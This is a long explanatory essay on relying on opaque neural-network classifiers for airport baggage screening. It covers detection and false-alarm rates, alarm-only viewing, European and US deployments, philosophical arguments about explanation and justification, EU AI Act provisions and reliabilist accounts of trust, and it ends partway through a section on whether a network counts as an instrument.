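# Relying on a black-box classifier in safety screening

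## The baggage detector and what its operator knows

Automated prohibited-items detection software (APIDS) searches X-ray images of baggage for guns, knives and other things that passengers may not take into an aircraft cabin. Its makers train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, on images that people have already labelled, rather than writing rules for what a gun looks like. Training adjusts the values until the program's outputs mostly match the labels. An airport that buys such a detector can learn what kinds of images it was trained on and how often it is right in tests, but not how it reached its result for a particular bag. Engineers and philosophers call such a system a black box because the user can observe what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the reasoning in between.

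An error at a checkpoint may let a weapon onto an aircraft, which is a reason to want more than a good test score. But people rely on many instruments they do not understand. Whether knowing a detector's training data and test record is enough to rely on it depends a good deal on how it processes a bag and how the airport uses it.

### One bag, from the belt to the search table

A belt carries the bag through a scanner. Older checkpoint scanners make flat X-ray pictures, while newer ones use computed tomography (CT), also used in hospitals, which combines X-ray measurements from many angles. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening at US airports. Its public web page *Computed Tomography* describes the result as a 3-D image that an officer can rotate 360 degrees.

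The software receives that image as a block of numbers, one for each small piece of the bag's volume. The network multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, using values fixed during training, and produces a score. Training has pushed the score up for images with a prohibited item in them and down for images without one. A high score on a new bag is evidence of a prohibited item only to the extent that the bag resembles the training bags in the relevant respects. The system compares the score with a threshold that people choose. If the score is above the threshold, the detector raises an alarm, which means that the bag may contain a prohibited item. Otherwise it gives a clear, which means only that the detector found no prohibited item, not that the bag doesn't contain one.

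An alarm usually comes with a mark on the image. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021), the internal watchdog of TSA's parent department, reported that TSA required its checkpoint CT systems to highlight a "region of interest" automatically. The screener can see from the mark where to look, but not why the software picked out the hair dryer.

A screener then has to find out whether the alarm is right. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2023) calls this step "alarm resolution". The screener may resolve the alarm by rotating the image on the screen, or may have to search the bag by hand.

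Separate software detects explosives. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), airports in the European Union may use APIDS on cabin baggage only in combination with an explosive detection system. After an explosives alarm, staff must screen the bag again by an additional method, while a prohibited-item alarm ends when the screener is satisfied that no prohibited article is getting through.

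### Four results and two rates

A bag either holds a prohibited item or does not, and the detector either alarms or clears. That makes four possible results.

| | Detector alarms | Detector clears |
|---|---|---|
| **Bag holds a prohibited item** | correct alarm | miss |
| **Bag is harmless** | false alarm | correct clear |

Two rates summarise the table, and each of them uses one row only. The detection rate is the share of bags holding a prohibited item on which the detector alarms:

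detection rate = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + misses)

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags on which it alarms:

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct clears)

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because software that alarmed on every bag would have a detection rate of 100%. This is why regulators set limits on both. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists what a TSA detection standard contains, which is the items that equipment must detect, a minimum detection rate, and a maximum false alarm rate. If an airport lowers the threshold, the detector catches more weapons but also stops more harmless bags, so a quoted pair of rates describes the detector at only one setting.

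The chance that a bag with an alarm holds a weapon depends on both rates and on prevalence, the share of all screened bags that hold a prohibited item.

The operator can detect false alarms more easily than misses. Staff discover a false alarm within minutes, when they search the bag. If the detector misses a dangerous item, the passenger leaves with it, and unless somebody finds it later, the airport's records look the same as if the bag had been harmless.

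### Why the box is black

People call a system a black box for largely unrelated reasons. The philosopher Creel distinguishes three in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. A company or government may conceal how the system works. It may disclose this, but to users who lack the training to understand it. Or the system may remain opaque even to skilled people with full access to it, because its calculation does not take the form of reasons that a human could understand as an explanation.

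Creel herself is interested in systems that are opaque even to experts, and one of her examples comes from particle physics. Researchers at the Large Hadron Collider must discard all but 100 of the 600 million collisions their instruments detect each second, and some of them were considering deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for the sorting. The new algorithms were faster, but nobody could reconstruct why they kept one collision and dropped another. Some physicists called the prospect of using them a nightmare. A bag that a detector clears is much like a discarded collision, at least when no human looks at it afterwards.

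Opacity also depends on what a person knows. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Zednik then groups the people around a machine-learning system by role: those who build it, those who feed it inputs and receive its outputs, those who act on the outputs, those who test or audit it, and those whom the resulting decisions affect. At a checkpoint, the screener receives the output and usually acts on it too. The test laboratory and the national authority test or audit the system, and the decisions affect the passenger, who may have to wait while someone unpacks a bag. These people need different knowledge, and there is no reason to expect one explanation to serve them all.

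An airport that buys a detector faces secrecy, lack of training and unreadable reasoning together. Some of the secrecy comes from the maker, which has a commercial interest in keeping its code and training images private, and some comes from governments. The EU regulation provides for three APIDS standards but leaves their detailed requirements to a separate Commission decision. The parent regulation, reproduced in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Common basic standards for aviation security regulation* (2023), directs that measures containing sensitive security information should not be published. This is sensible, since smugglers could use the information, but it also prevents outsiders from looking up what detection rate a listed detector had to reach.

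A contract or a regulator with the power to demand documents can overcome secrecy, and hiring someone with the right training can make up for a lack of expertise. Neither solves the problem of unreadable reasoning, because the people who built the network don't have the explanation either. Zednik observes that developers typically have access to all of the network's internal values and are often the first to call for further explanations. If the maker sent the airport the complete file, the airport would have only a very long list of numbers. Zednik treats the limit as a practical one, set by time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis may reduce it.

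The airport can still know a fair amount about the detector. Creel counts knowing how a program actually ran, on which hardware and with which input, as a distinct form of transparency. An airport can know part of this: the software version, the scanner model, the trays, the stored image of a given bag, the score and the threshold. It can also get test results and a description of the training images if it insists on them.

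### Who looks at the image

The same software can do quite different jobs, depending on when a human sees the picture.

The cautious arrangement uses the detector as a cue. A screener views every image, and the software adds a mark where it finds something. The US Department of Homeland Security tried an algorithm in this way at the Las Vegas airport in 2021. American Security Today's *S&T Funded Weapons-Detection Algorithm Studied at LV Intl Airport* described it as giving the officer a second set of "eyes" during manual review. If the detector misses a gun here, the screener may still see it. (Whether screeners stay as alert with a machine beside them is a separate matter.)

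In alarm-only viewing, which vendors call "image on alarm only", a human sees a bag's image only if the detector alarms. The EU regulation allows this in one short provision. Where an airport uses plain X-ray equipment, the screener must view each image, but where it uses an explosive detection system, either the screener must view each image or APIDS must analyse it. When the detector only provides a cue, a screener also judges the images it clears. In alarm-only viewing no screener sees those images, so the checkpoint misses whatever the detector misses unless another check catches it.

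The volume of work makes automated detection attractive. CDO Magazine's *TSA to use AI to detect prohibited items at US airports* reported that David Pekoske, then head of TSA, told a House subcommittee that a peak day of 3.1 million passengers meant well over 6 million images for officers to review. He also said TSA had found in its own testing that the constant review was very fatiguing.

A checkpoint could go further and have no human look at all. The machine would then handle alarms too, for instance by holding the bag until the passenger removes the item and scans it again. The EU rule excludes this for cabin baggage because it requires a screener to resolve every prohibited-item alarm. The nearest American project is self-service screening, in which passengers complete the process and resolve alarms with minimal help from an officer. TSA (2025) told Congress that it had assessed an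 integrated system in fiscal year 2023, in a laboratory with mock passengers.

### What is in use in 2026

In Europe, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, coordinates the testing. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, laboratories in the member states test equipment against common standards, ECAC publishes the configurations that pass, and a pass makes the equipment automatically eligible for EU approval. TSA joined the process as an associated authority in June 2025.

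The 28 July 2026 edition of the APIDS list names two detectors, both at Standard 1 (ECAC, 2026). One, from the software company SeeTrue, runs on the Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT scanners and has a notification dated 7 January. The other, from Smiths Detection, which makes both scanners and software, runs on the company's own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX and has a notification dated 10 April. The entries give the algorithm's version number, the document that governs how staff use the equipment, and the part numbers of the plastic trays.

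The trade press overstated the April listing. ECAC attaches a note to its lists saying that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, that national authorities remain responsible for both, and that the result holds only for the listed configuration. Yet *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reported certification by ECAC and approval for alarm-only work. A SeeTrue announcement carried by AAP also used the word "certified" and said the listing enables alarm-only viewing.

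National authorities had moved earlier. ASDNews' *Smiths Detection Becomes 1st and Only Supplier to Receive* (2024), a company announcement, reported that the Dutch security coordinator had approved the Smiths software after tests by TNO, a research organisation. In Germany, the Interior Ministry worked out certification requirements with the Federal Police. In January 2026, the operator of Frankfurt Airport said that APIDS was running on more than 50 Smiths CT scanners across all its terminals. According to Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*, the software helps staff evaluate the images, and staff make the final decisions. That sounds like a cue, though the description also fits alarm-only viewing.

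The American evidence is thinner because most of it comes from the sellers. SeeTrue (2026) announced on 7 July that its software was the first AI product with TSA certification for the ConneCT scanner, and that it was running in some PreCheck lanes, which are for travellers TSA has vetted in advance, at airports serving World Cup host cities. Smiths Detection claimed certification for "prohibited item" software on 27 August, but described the certificate as proof of meeting TSA's most rigorous standard for explosives (the date is from Airport Improvement's *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening*, 2026). This makes it hard to tell how much the certificate covers guns and knives.

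SeeTrue (2026) reported on 16 June that TSA and a Homeland Security laboratory had demonstrated its alarm-only product at Nashville's airport, after laboratory tests and an earlier demonstration in Las Vegas. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate. It also leaves unclear whether officers were viewing the cleared bags in parallel, which matters because a trial relies much less on the detector if officers check those bags too.

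The US government's own account is more general. ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), which the United States presented to a regional meeting of aviation directors, confirms that TSA has a deep-learning algorithm for prohibited items in carry-on bags and is expanding what it can detect. The stated aim is to let officers concentrate on bags with alarms, which suggests alarm-only viewing. The paper also says that AI will support the expertise of staff, not replace it.

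Who counts as the operator also varies. Frankfurt's airport company manages its own security checks, while in the United States TSA has mostly run them. That may change. FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* describes Gold+, a voluntary TSA programme under which airports would work with vendors who supply both the screening technology and the workforce. The party that relies on the detector would then buy it from a company that also runs the screening lane.

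### An invented airport

Since the real rates are mostly secret, the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an airport screens 20,000 bags a day and one bag in 100,000 holds a firearm, which comes to one firearm every five days on average. For simplicity, firearms are the only prohibited item that counts. The detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. An airport with a different threshold or different passengers would have to use its own figures.

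## Whether the decision calls for an explanation

At the hypothetical airport, a false-alarm rate of 3% means staff stop about 600 harmless bags a day. The owners may well ask why, and nobody can tell them what in the network's calculation pushed the score over the threshold. Whether the airport has wronged them depends on whether it owed them such an explanation.

### Which decisions need reasons

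In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Robbins (2019) argues that we should demand explanations for particular decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Microsoft, Google and the drafters of the EU's ethics guidelines had all applied the demand to AI instead, by adopting some version of the principle that AI must be "explicable", so that a person can find out how it reached a decision.

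He argues that explanations let people keep control of decisions. If they know which considerations led to a decision, they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. A general account of the mechanism doesn't give them this control. When Google's software labelled two black people as gorillas, nobody would have been satisfied to hear that the picture resembled training pictures with that label. A good record doesn't explain a particular decision either. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, her reputation doesn't explain why she left it there. By this standard, an airport doesn't explain an alarm to a passenger by quoting the detector's test results.

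But people ask for reasons only some of the time. Robbins expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, because hitting hurts someone. He doesn't mind when she can't say why she suddenly started to dance. It would be odd to conclude from the first case that children must be able to explain everything they do. Similarly, a bank owes an applicant reasons for refusing a loan, whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision.

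Robbins concludes that a black box should not make any decision that requires an explanation. For such decisions he would allow only the older kind of automation, in which programmers write the considerations into the code. He also thinks explainable machine learning would be redundant, because anyone able to check the considerations it uses could have programmed them directly. If a decision requires no explanation, the machine's opacity is no objection to using it, and it should be judged on how well it performs.

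Several of Robbins's examples are close to baggage screening. A bank's software flags a card payment as fraudulent, and the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer knows whether she made the purchase. A classifier labels a mole as malignant, and the patient has a biopsy. Doctors also judge moles by looking at them, and find it hard to say what a malignant one looks like. A third program monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator to voice patterns that go with cardiac arrest. He reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average.

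None of these jobs is harmless. A missed melanoma can kill, and a locked card can strand a traveller. Yet Robbins says that decisions capable of causing harm, broadly construed, are the ones that require explanation. He concedes that showing that an algorithm carries no risk would be very hard, and that somebody would first have to set a standard of acceptable risk, but he doesn't propose one. Without such a standard, his argument doesn't settle whether a weapon detector's decisions require explanation. Most of its alarms delay somebody by a few minutes, but a few of its errors could be very serious.

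### What opening the bag settles

In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) gives a better reason for letting a black box do such work. Robbins sorts outputs by whether anyone can verify them independently of the machine.

Suppose a hiring program labels someone a "good candidate". Hiring committees can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, and even if the person does well in the job, someone better may have been turned away. People therefore need to judge the considerations behind the label, which an opaque program hides. A program's classification of a mole, by contrast, can be checked with a biopsy, which shows whether the mole is cancerous. Similarly, if a face-recognition program identifies the wrong person, somebody can look at the face or ask for identification. Robbins argues that a doctor who can order a biopsy already has all the control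 that an explanation could give her. Learning that the program reacted to the edge of the mole might interest a cancer researcher, but it adds nothing ethically.

A bag is about as easy to check as anything in Robbins's examples. When the detector alarms, a screener can open the bag and see whether it holds a knife or something harmless, such as a metal comb. This also lets a laboratory measure the detection rate by packing a thousand bags, putting knives in some of them and counting the alarms. Nobody could measure a detection rate for good candidates this way.

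Whether an output can be verified is a separate question from how much harm a mistake could do. Nobody can verify the outputs of a program that picks out "beautiful" pictures, but little depends on them, while a weapon detector's outputs matter a great deal and can be verified by anyone with a search table. I think verifiability is the more useful test for an airport, since it would allow an opaque machine to be used for a dangerous job as long as somebody checks its outputs.

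That condition is harder to meet than the mole example suggests. A biopsy follows if the program labels the mole malignant, but the patient may go home without one if the program labels it benign. Similarly, staff could open a bag that the detector has cleared, but normally they don't. A check also has to come early enough. Looking at someone's passport limits the damage from a mistaken identification if staff do it at the counter, but not if they do it after the person has spent a night in a cell.

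Opening the bag also doesn't show whether the detector had an acceptable basis for its alarm. Robbins himself describes an algorithm that labels someone a dangerous criminal because of race. The person happens to be dangerous, so the label is correct, but the basis for it is still indefensible. A detector could likewise give more false alarms on bags that hold a certain religious object, and each search would show only that that bag was harmless. The airport could find the pattern without understanding the network, but it would have to keep records and compare false-alarm rates across different kinds of bags.

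### Whether a miss does harm

Robbins makes a stronger claim about the program that listens to emergency calls, which is that it cannot cause harm. At worst it fails to recognise a cardiac arrest. That is regrettable, he says, but the outcome would have been the same if the program had not been there. (He leaves out false alarms, which could presumably send an ambulance to the wrong address.)

The claim depends on the operator doing everything she would have done without the program. She still hears the whole call and can recognise the cardiac arrest herself. In a footnote, Robbins credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with the worry that operators may come to assume there is no heart attack unless the program finds one. If they do, the program's failure to detect one could cause the operator to miss it too.

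The claim may well hold when a baggage detector works as a cue. If the screener examines unmarked images as carefully as she did without the software, its misses don't make screening any worse.

The claim fails in alarm-only viewing because no screener looks at the bags the detector clears, and a screener would have seen some of the guns it misses. This is unrelated to the quality of the software, since the same algorithm, with the same detection rate, can have harmless misses in one lane and harmful misses in another.

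Suppose that 100 bags with firearms pass through the checkpoint, and that screeners who view every image without software would find 85 of the firearms. Suppose also that the detector alarms on 95 of the bags, that screeners find the firearm after each alarm, and that they would have found three of the five firearms the detector misses. If screeners view only the images that set off an alarm, they will miss three firearms that they would have found under the old procedure but find 13 that they would have missed, so total misses will fall from 15 to five.

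An airport could reasonably choose the new procedure on those figures. But three of the detector's misses did harm, so the airport would have to say that the trade-off was worth making.

### The case for owing an explanation

Someone who loses out in such an exchange may not be satisfied by a defence of the policy as a whole. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' federation BEUC, argues that, in automated decisions generally, people who don't know why a decision went against them can't challenge it when it is unfair or mistaken, and that the companies using such systems then escape proper scrutiny. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium), adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

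Robbins holds that the possibility of harm creates the need for reasons, but also asks how someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would know that they had been harmed. This is a real difficulty for the view, because a wrongful refusal looks just like a deserved one to the applicant. If people could ask for reasons only after showing that they had been wronged, many would never be able to ask.

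Supporters of explanation also appeal to the needs of the person using the system. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, survey a large literature that describes explainable systems as safer, more accountable and easier to trust. They quote Ribeiro and colleagues, computer scientists who say that understanding the reasons behind a prediction is fundamental if one plans to act on it, as screeners do all day. Babic and Cohen do not dispute these aims, but they object that the usual methods construct an explanation afterwards, which may not give the actual reasons for the output.

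BEUC's examples are decisions about things like credit, insurance, jobs and housing, where there is usually no equivalent of opening a bag to check. Robbins partly agrees with BEUC about those decisions. Both think a refused applicant should have reasons, but Robbins would keep black boxes out of such decisions altogether. A passenger whose bag sets off a false alarm is better placed than that applicant, because within minutes of the search everyone can see that the alarm was false, and explaining how the network reached its result would not make this any clearer.

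The passenger whose bag sets off the detector on every trip has a better claim to an explanation. Each search clears him, but he doesn't learn what to pack differently. Robbins mentions in a footnote that people can use explanations to learn what to change to get a better result, and treats this use as separate from control. A screener who says "it's usually the battery pack" may be giving him all he needs, if she is right.

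### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

An airport that cannot explain an alarm may still be able to defend what it did. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base their position in *Justifiability and AI* on this difference. They borrow from the philosophy of action the distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act.

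Babic and colleagues give the example of a man called John, who suspects that he has a disease carried in the blood. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and notify him. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that explanation methods for AI are meant to provide something like motivating reasons and usually fail to. They think that people affected by a decision need a justification, and that humans can provide one without seeing inside the machine.

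They compare this to the work of an appeal court. The appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's judgment are sound and whether she made legal errors. He doesn't try to discover what really moved her, which she may not know herself. A process can also be transparent and still be unjustified. They imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donor organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car, so understanding how it works would be a reason to trust it less.

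Babic and colleagues call a system justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They see this as a way to apply Robbins's suggestion that the demand for an explanation should attach to the decision. The case may rest on the procedure, the outcomes, or both, and the outcomes can undermine a rule that seemed acceptable at first. Suppose doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, and turn away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The rule may still be justifiable if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the doctors are failing to recognise illness in Black patients. An airport that found very unequal false-alarm rates would likewise have to ask whether their cause makes the screening unjustifiable.

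They leave open exactly when someone is owed a justification. Demanding one for every prediction in high-frequency trading would make little sense, but a patient might claim one as a right when the decision concerns scarce medical care. For cases in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification, somewhat as they might apply for an appeal. They also worry about justifications that only placate people.

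That worry seems well founded at an airport, where "it's for your safety" could be said of any detector at any threshold. A serious justification has to include how many weapons the detector catches, how many harmless bags it stops, and how the alternative would have performed. Babic and colleagues want justifications to be transparent and accessible, but detection rates are mostly secret. A regulator who has seen the figures may have to judge the justification on the passenger's behalf, and the passenger then has to trust the regulator.

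### A bag search, a missed flight and an arrest

The three positions give different answers as the consequences of an alarm get worse.

Robbins nearly agrees with Babic and colleagues about an ordinary bag search, which is brief and checks whether the alarm was right. Robbins would ask for no explanation. Babic and colleagues would presumably want a justification for the practice of searching after an alarm, and perhaps a way to ask about an individual case. Even someone who thinks that passengers are owed reasons could accept a short answer that explains the screener's decision but not the network's calculation: the detector marked this part of the image, the screener couldn't rule out a knife, and so she opened the bag.

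Now suppose that the bag waits 40 minutes for a search and its owner misses her flight. The search shows that the alarm was false. On Robbins's 2019 view, the missed flight is harm, broadly construed, and somebody should explain it. But the alarm is only part of the cause, because the airport also decided how many people to put on the search tables, knowing roughly how many alarms to expect. A heat map of her suitcase wouldn't explain that decision. If she wants compensation, she needs to know when the alarm came, when the search began and why it took so long. These questions are about human decisions, and the airport should be able to answer them from its records.

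An arrest takes away someone's liberty, so on all three views the police owe reasons for it. It matters whether the arrest rests on the alarm or on what staff found in the bag. Once a screener has taken out a loaded pistol, the officer can cite the pistol as the reason, and how the detector arrived at its score no longer matters much. The owner may still say that he forgot the pistol or that someone else packed the bag, but the detector can't help settle those questions.

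An arrest based on the alarm alone would call for an explanation. Robbins imagines a police officer who tells a court that a criminal is high-risk, and a judge who asks what considerations support the label. An officer who had only the alarm could answer only that the detector is often right. That may be a good reason to open a bag, but it is a poor reason to arrest someone before checking what is inside.

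### What the law requires

Two duties in the EU's AI Act seem to apply to a baggage detector. *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 13 takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and involve systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of high-risk uses.

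Even where Article 86 applies, its wording doesn't obviously require anyone to read a network's reasoning. The short answer at the search table describes the detector's role and the main elements of the decision. The article also excludes some physical safety systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's summary, notes that people cannot use the right to an explanation for AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity.

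The Act treats airport security equipment separately. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to a system that is high-risk because of its connection with products covered by certain older laws. One of those laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), the parent law on airport screening. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote Article 2(2) but kept this separate treatment. Articles 13 and 86 are not among the articles that apply.

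Article 102 links the two laws and took effect on the same day (European Union, *Article 102*, 2024). It adds an instruction to the aviation regulation that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" in new detailed rules on approving and using AI security equipment (European Commission, *Article 102*, 2024). Those requirements include Article 13 but not the right in Article 86. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lawmakers wanted to avoid interfering with each sector's existing authorities and approval procedures.

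Article 102 imposes a fairly weak duty. It requires those who write the rules, not the airport, to take requirements into account, which is less than having to meet them. As worded, it applies to measures yet to be adopted, so the 2023 APIDS provisions stand until the Commission revises them. Because the detailed standards are not public, outsiders may also find it hard to tell what difference the article has made.

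The Omnibus also changed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Alarm-only viewing would probably still be a safety component even if its maker sold it as a way to shorten queues.

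European data-protection law may separately provide a right to an explanation, but Babic and Cohen list scholars on both sides of that question. The recital that Robbins quotes concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and evaluate "personal aspects" of someone. That description fits a suitcase scan poorly, particularly when a screener has to resolve each alarm.

In October 2022, the White House science office included "notice and explanation" in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with the stated purpose of letting people understand how and why an automated system contributes to outcomes that affect them. Babic and Cohen thought it unclear what this would require in practice, but probably reasons clear enough to allow a review of the decision. For a bag search, the screener could supply most of those reasons herself.

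## Why a tested record can justify trust in an unexplained output

Even if an airport doesn't have to explain to anyone how the network calculates its output, its staff need some reason to believe that output. The obvious reason is the detector's record, because if it has usually been right about similar bags, it is probably right about the bag being screened.

In this section, "trust" means reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, point out that we expect something more from people we trust, such as goodwill or commitment. That is why a friend can betray us by revealing a secret, but a car doesn't betray us by failing to start. A passenger may trust the airport in this fuller sense, but she can only rely on the detector.

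### The argument for a single bag

The argument from the record runs as follows:

1. On bags of a certain kind, the detector has been right at a known rate.
2. This bag is of that kind.
3. Nothing suggests that this bag is an exception.
4. So the detector's output for this bag deserves trust at that rate.

The premises can all be true and the output still wrong, which is why the conclusion mentions a rate.

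To establish how often a detector is right, testers have to run it on bags whose contents they know, and on enough of them to rule out luck. The rate they measure must also fit the question, because the share of threats the detector catches (its detection rate) is different from the share of its alarms that are correct.

To show that a bag is like the bags in the test, the airport has to compare conditions at its checkpoint with those in the test. It can easily check whether the equipment matches. It is harder to know whether passengers pack the way the testers did, and harder still to know what weapons people will try to hide.

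Finding no signs that a bag is an exception is evidence that it is ordinary only if someone would have noticed such signs. A screener who views the image may see that the scan is blurred or that a dense block hides half the bag. In alarm-only viewing, screeners don't see the images of bags the detector clears, so unless the equipment checks for bad images automatically, the airport is only assuming that those bags are ordinary.

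### Reliabilism, for people and for software

This argument holds only if a person can be justified in believing something without knowing how the process behind the belief works. According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands the process. For example, a child who sees a dog in a well-lit room is justified in believing that a dog is there, although she knows nothing about the retina.

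The philosopher Juan Durán has applied the idea to software under the name computational reliabilism, first to computer simulations and then to medicine. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can't follow the calculation, but they are justified in believing that a dose is correct if the program reliably gives correct doses.

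Someone might reply that the staff should first ask for an explanation of the dose. Durán and Jongsma answer that another program would have to produce it, as a heat map for instance, and the staff would then need a reason to believe the heat map. If they asked a third program to explain the second, they would have the same problem again. At some point they have to rely on a program because of evidence that it works. (They don't dismiss transparency altogether, and would count it as one source of evidence among others.)

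*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. On its own, this is a poor standard for detecting something rare. At the invented airport, where one bag in 100,000 holds a firearm, a machine that cleared every bag would be right 99.999% of the time but miss every firearm. The detector would be right only about 97% of the time because of its false alarms. A single accuracy score for all bags therefore cannot replace the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

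Durán treats reliability as a propensity, meaning a tendency to give right answers over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. He therefore doesn't think counting correct outputs is enough. A good record is evidence of this tendency, but a bad detector can have a good record by luck. Suppose two detectors have each caught the last ten knives. One recognises blades, while the other reacts to a type of bag that happened to hold all ten. Their records are identical, but only the first is likely to catch a knife in a different type of bag.

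### Evidence beyond the score

People need what Durán calls reliability indicators to tell such detectors apart. Durán and Jongsma list four. Developers can verify and validate a program by comparing its answers with known solutions and real-world data. They can check its robustness by testing whether a result reflects the thing they are studying or only a quirk of the model. They can also look at how similar methods have performed in the past and draw on the judgement of experts in the field.

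In his 2025 chapter, Durán extends the list and sorts it into three groups. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, how the developers collected their data, and how the program handles errors. The second is whether the program fits established findings in the relevant science. The third is scrutiny by other people, who debate the results and try to replicate them. A baggage detector is likely to do worst on the third, because secrecy keeps most outsiders from taking part.

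These indicators can reveal a problem before it shows up in the record. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose software errors led to radiation overdoses. Durán notes that its makers hadn't tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators had too little training to understand them, and no backup mechanism could stop a software failure from becoming a catastrophe. An inspector could have found all of this before the machine harmed anyone.

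Durán also uses the indicators to reject a program with an excellent score. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán reads as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in calling a person a criminal based on its output. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the study of crime suggests that a face reveals it.

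A simpler objection to the face classifier may be that its record never covered the people to whom someone might apply it. Durán himself doubts that it would remain accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. Whether or not he is right, there is better reason to trust a weapon detector. X-rays register a knife's shape and density, so there is good reason to expect the image to show whether a knife is present. A program that claimed to identify dangerous passengers from their faces would have no such support.

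The theory's main weakness is that it lacks a method for combining the indicators. Durán leaves open which indicator should take precedence when they conflict. Durán and Pozzi add that people rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have carry too much weight, a problem they call "the tyranny of the few". An airport that knows only that its detector passed an official test has this problem.

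### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex London argues from such cases that doctors may use an accurate program that nobody can explain. According to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, London asks why machines should meet a standard that doctors often fail to meet. A hospital that chose a less accurate program because it was easier to understand would leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests.

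A convincing explanation can be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Patients would have been better off with earlier trials.

An airport could make a similar case for an opaque detector. Suppose it catches 95 firearms in 100, while an understandable detector with the same false-alarm rate catches 85. Anyone who prefers the understandable detector has to explain what makes up for missing ten more firearms in every 100.

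London's claim is about fields in which people know little about the underlying causes, and baggage screening isn't quite such a field. People know what a gun is and how X-rays pass through metal, and a screener can point to the barrel on the screen. But nobody has managed to write rules that pick out a gun from every angle in a crowded bag. So the case for tolerating an opaque detector has to rest on how hard recognition is, and it would weaken if someone built an understandable detector that worked as well.

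A trial also supports a drug only for the illness and the kinds of patients it tested. Durán describes a network that predicted the risks of pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as low risk. This was statistically accurate because hospitals gave asthmatic patients more aggressive care. But a doctor who used the score to decide how much care a new patient needed would have been relying on it for something nobody had tested. The comparison with drugs is also limited because a smuggler, unlike an illness, may try to find out what the detector misses.

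### Whether the detector is an instrument

A drug acts through the same chemistry in each new patient, even if nobody understands the chemistry. It is less clear what a neural network carries over from one case to the next. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks whether scientists can rely on a network as they do on an instrument, or only because of its past record. He thinks they can be justified in relying on networks, but that neither of these explains why.

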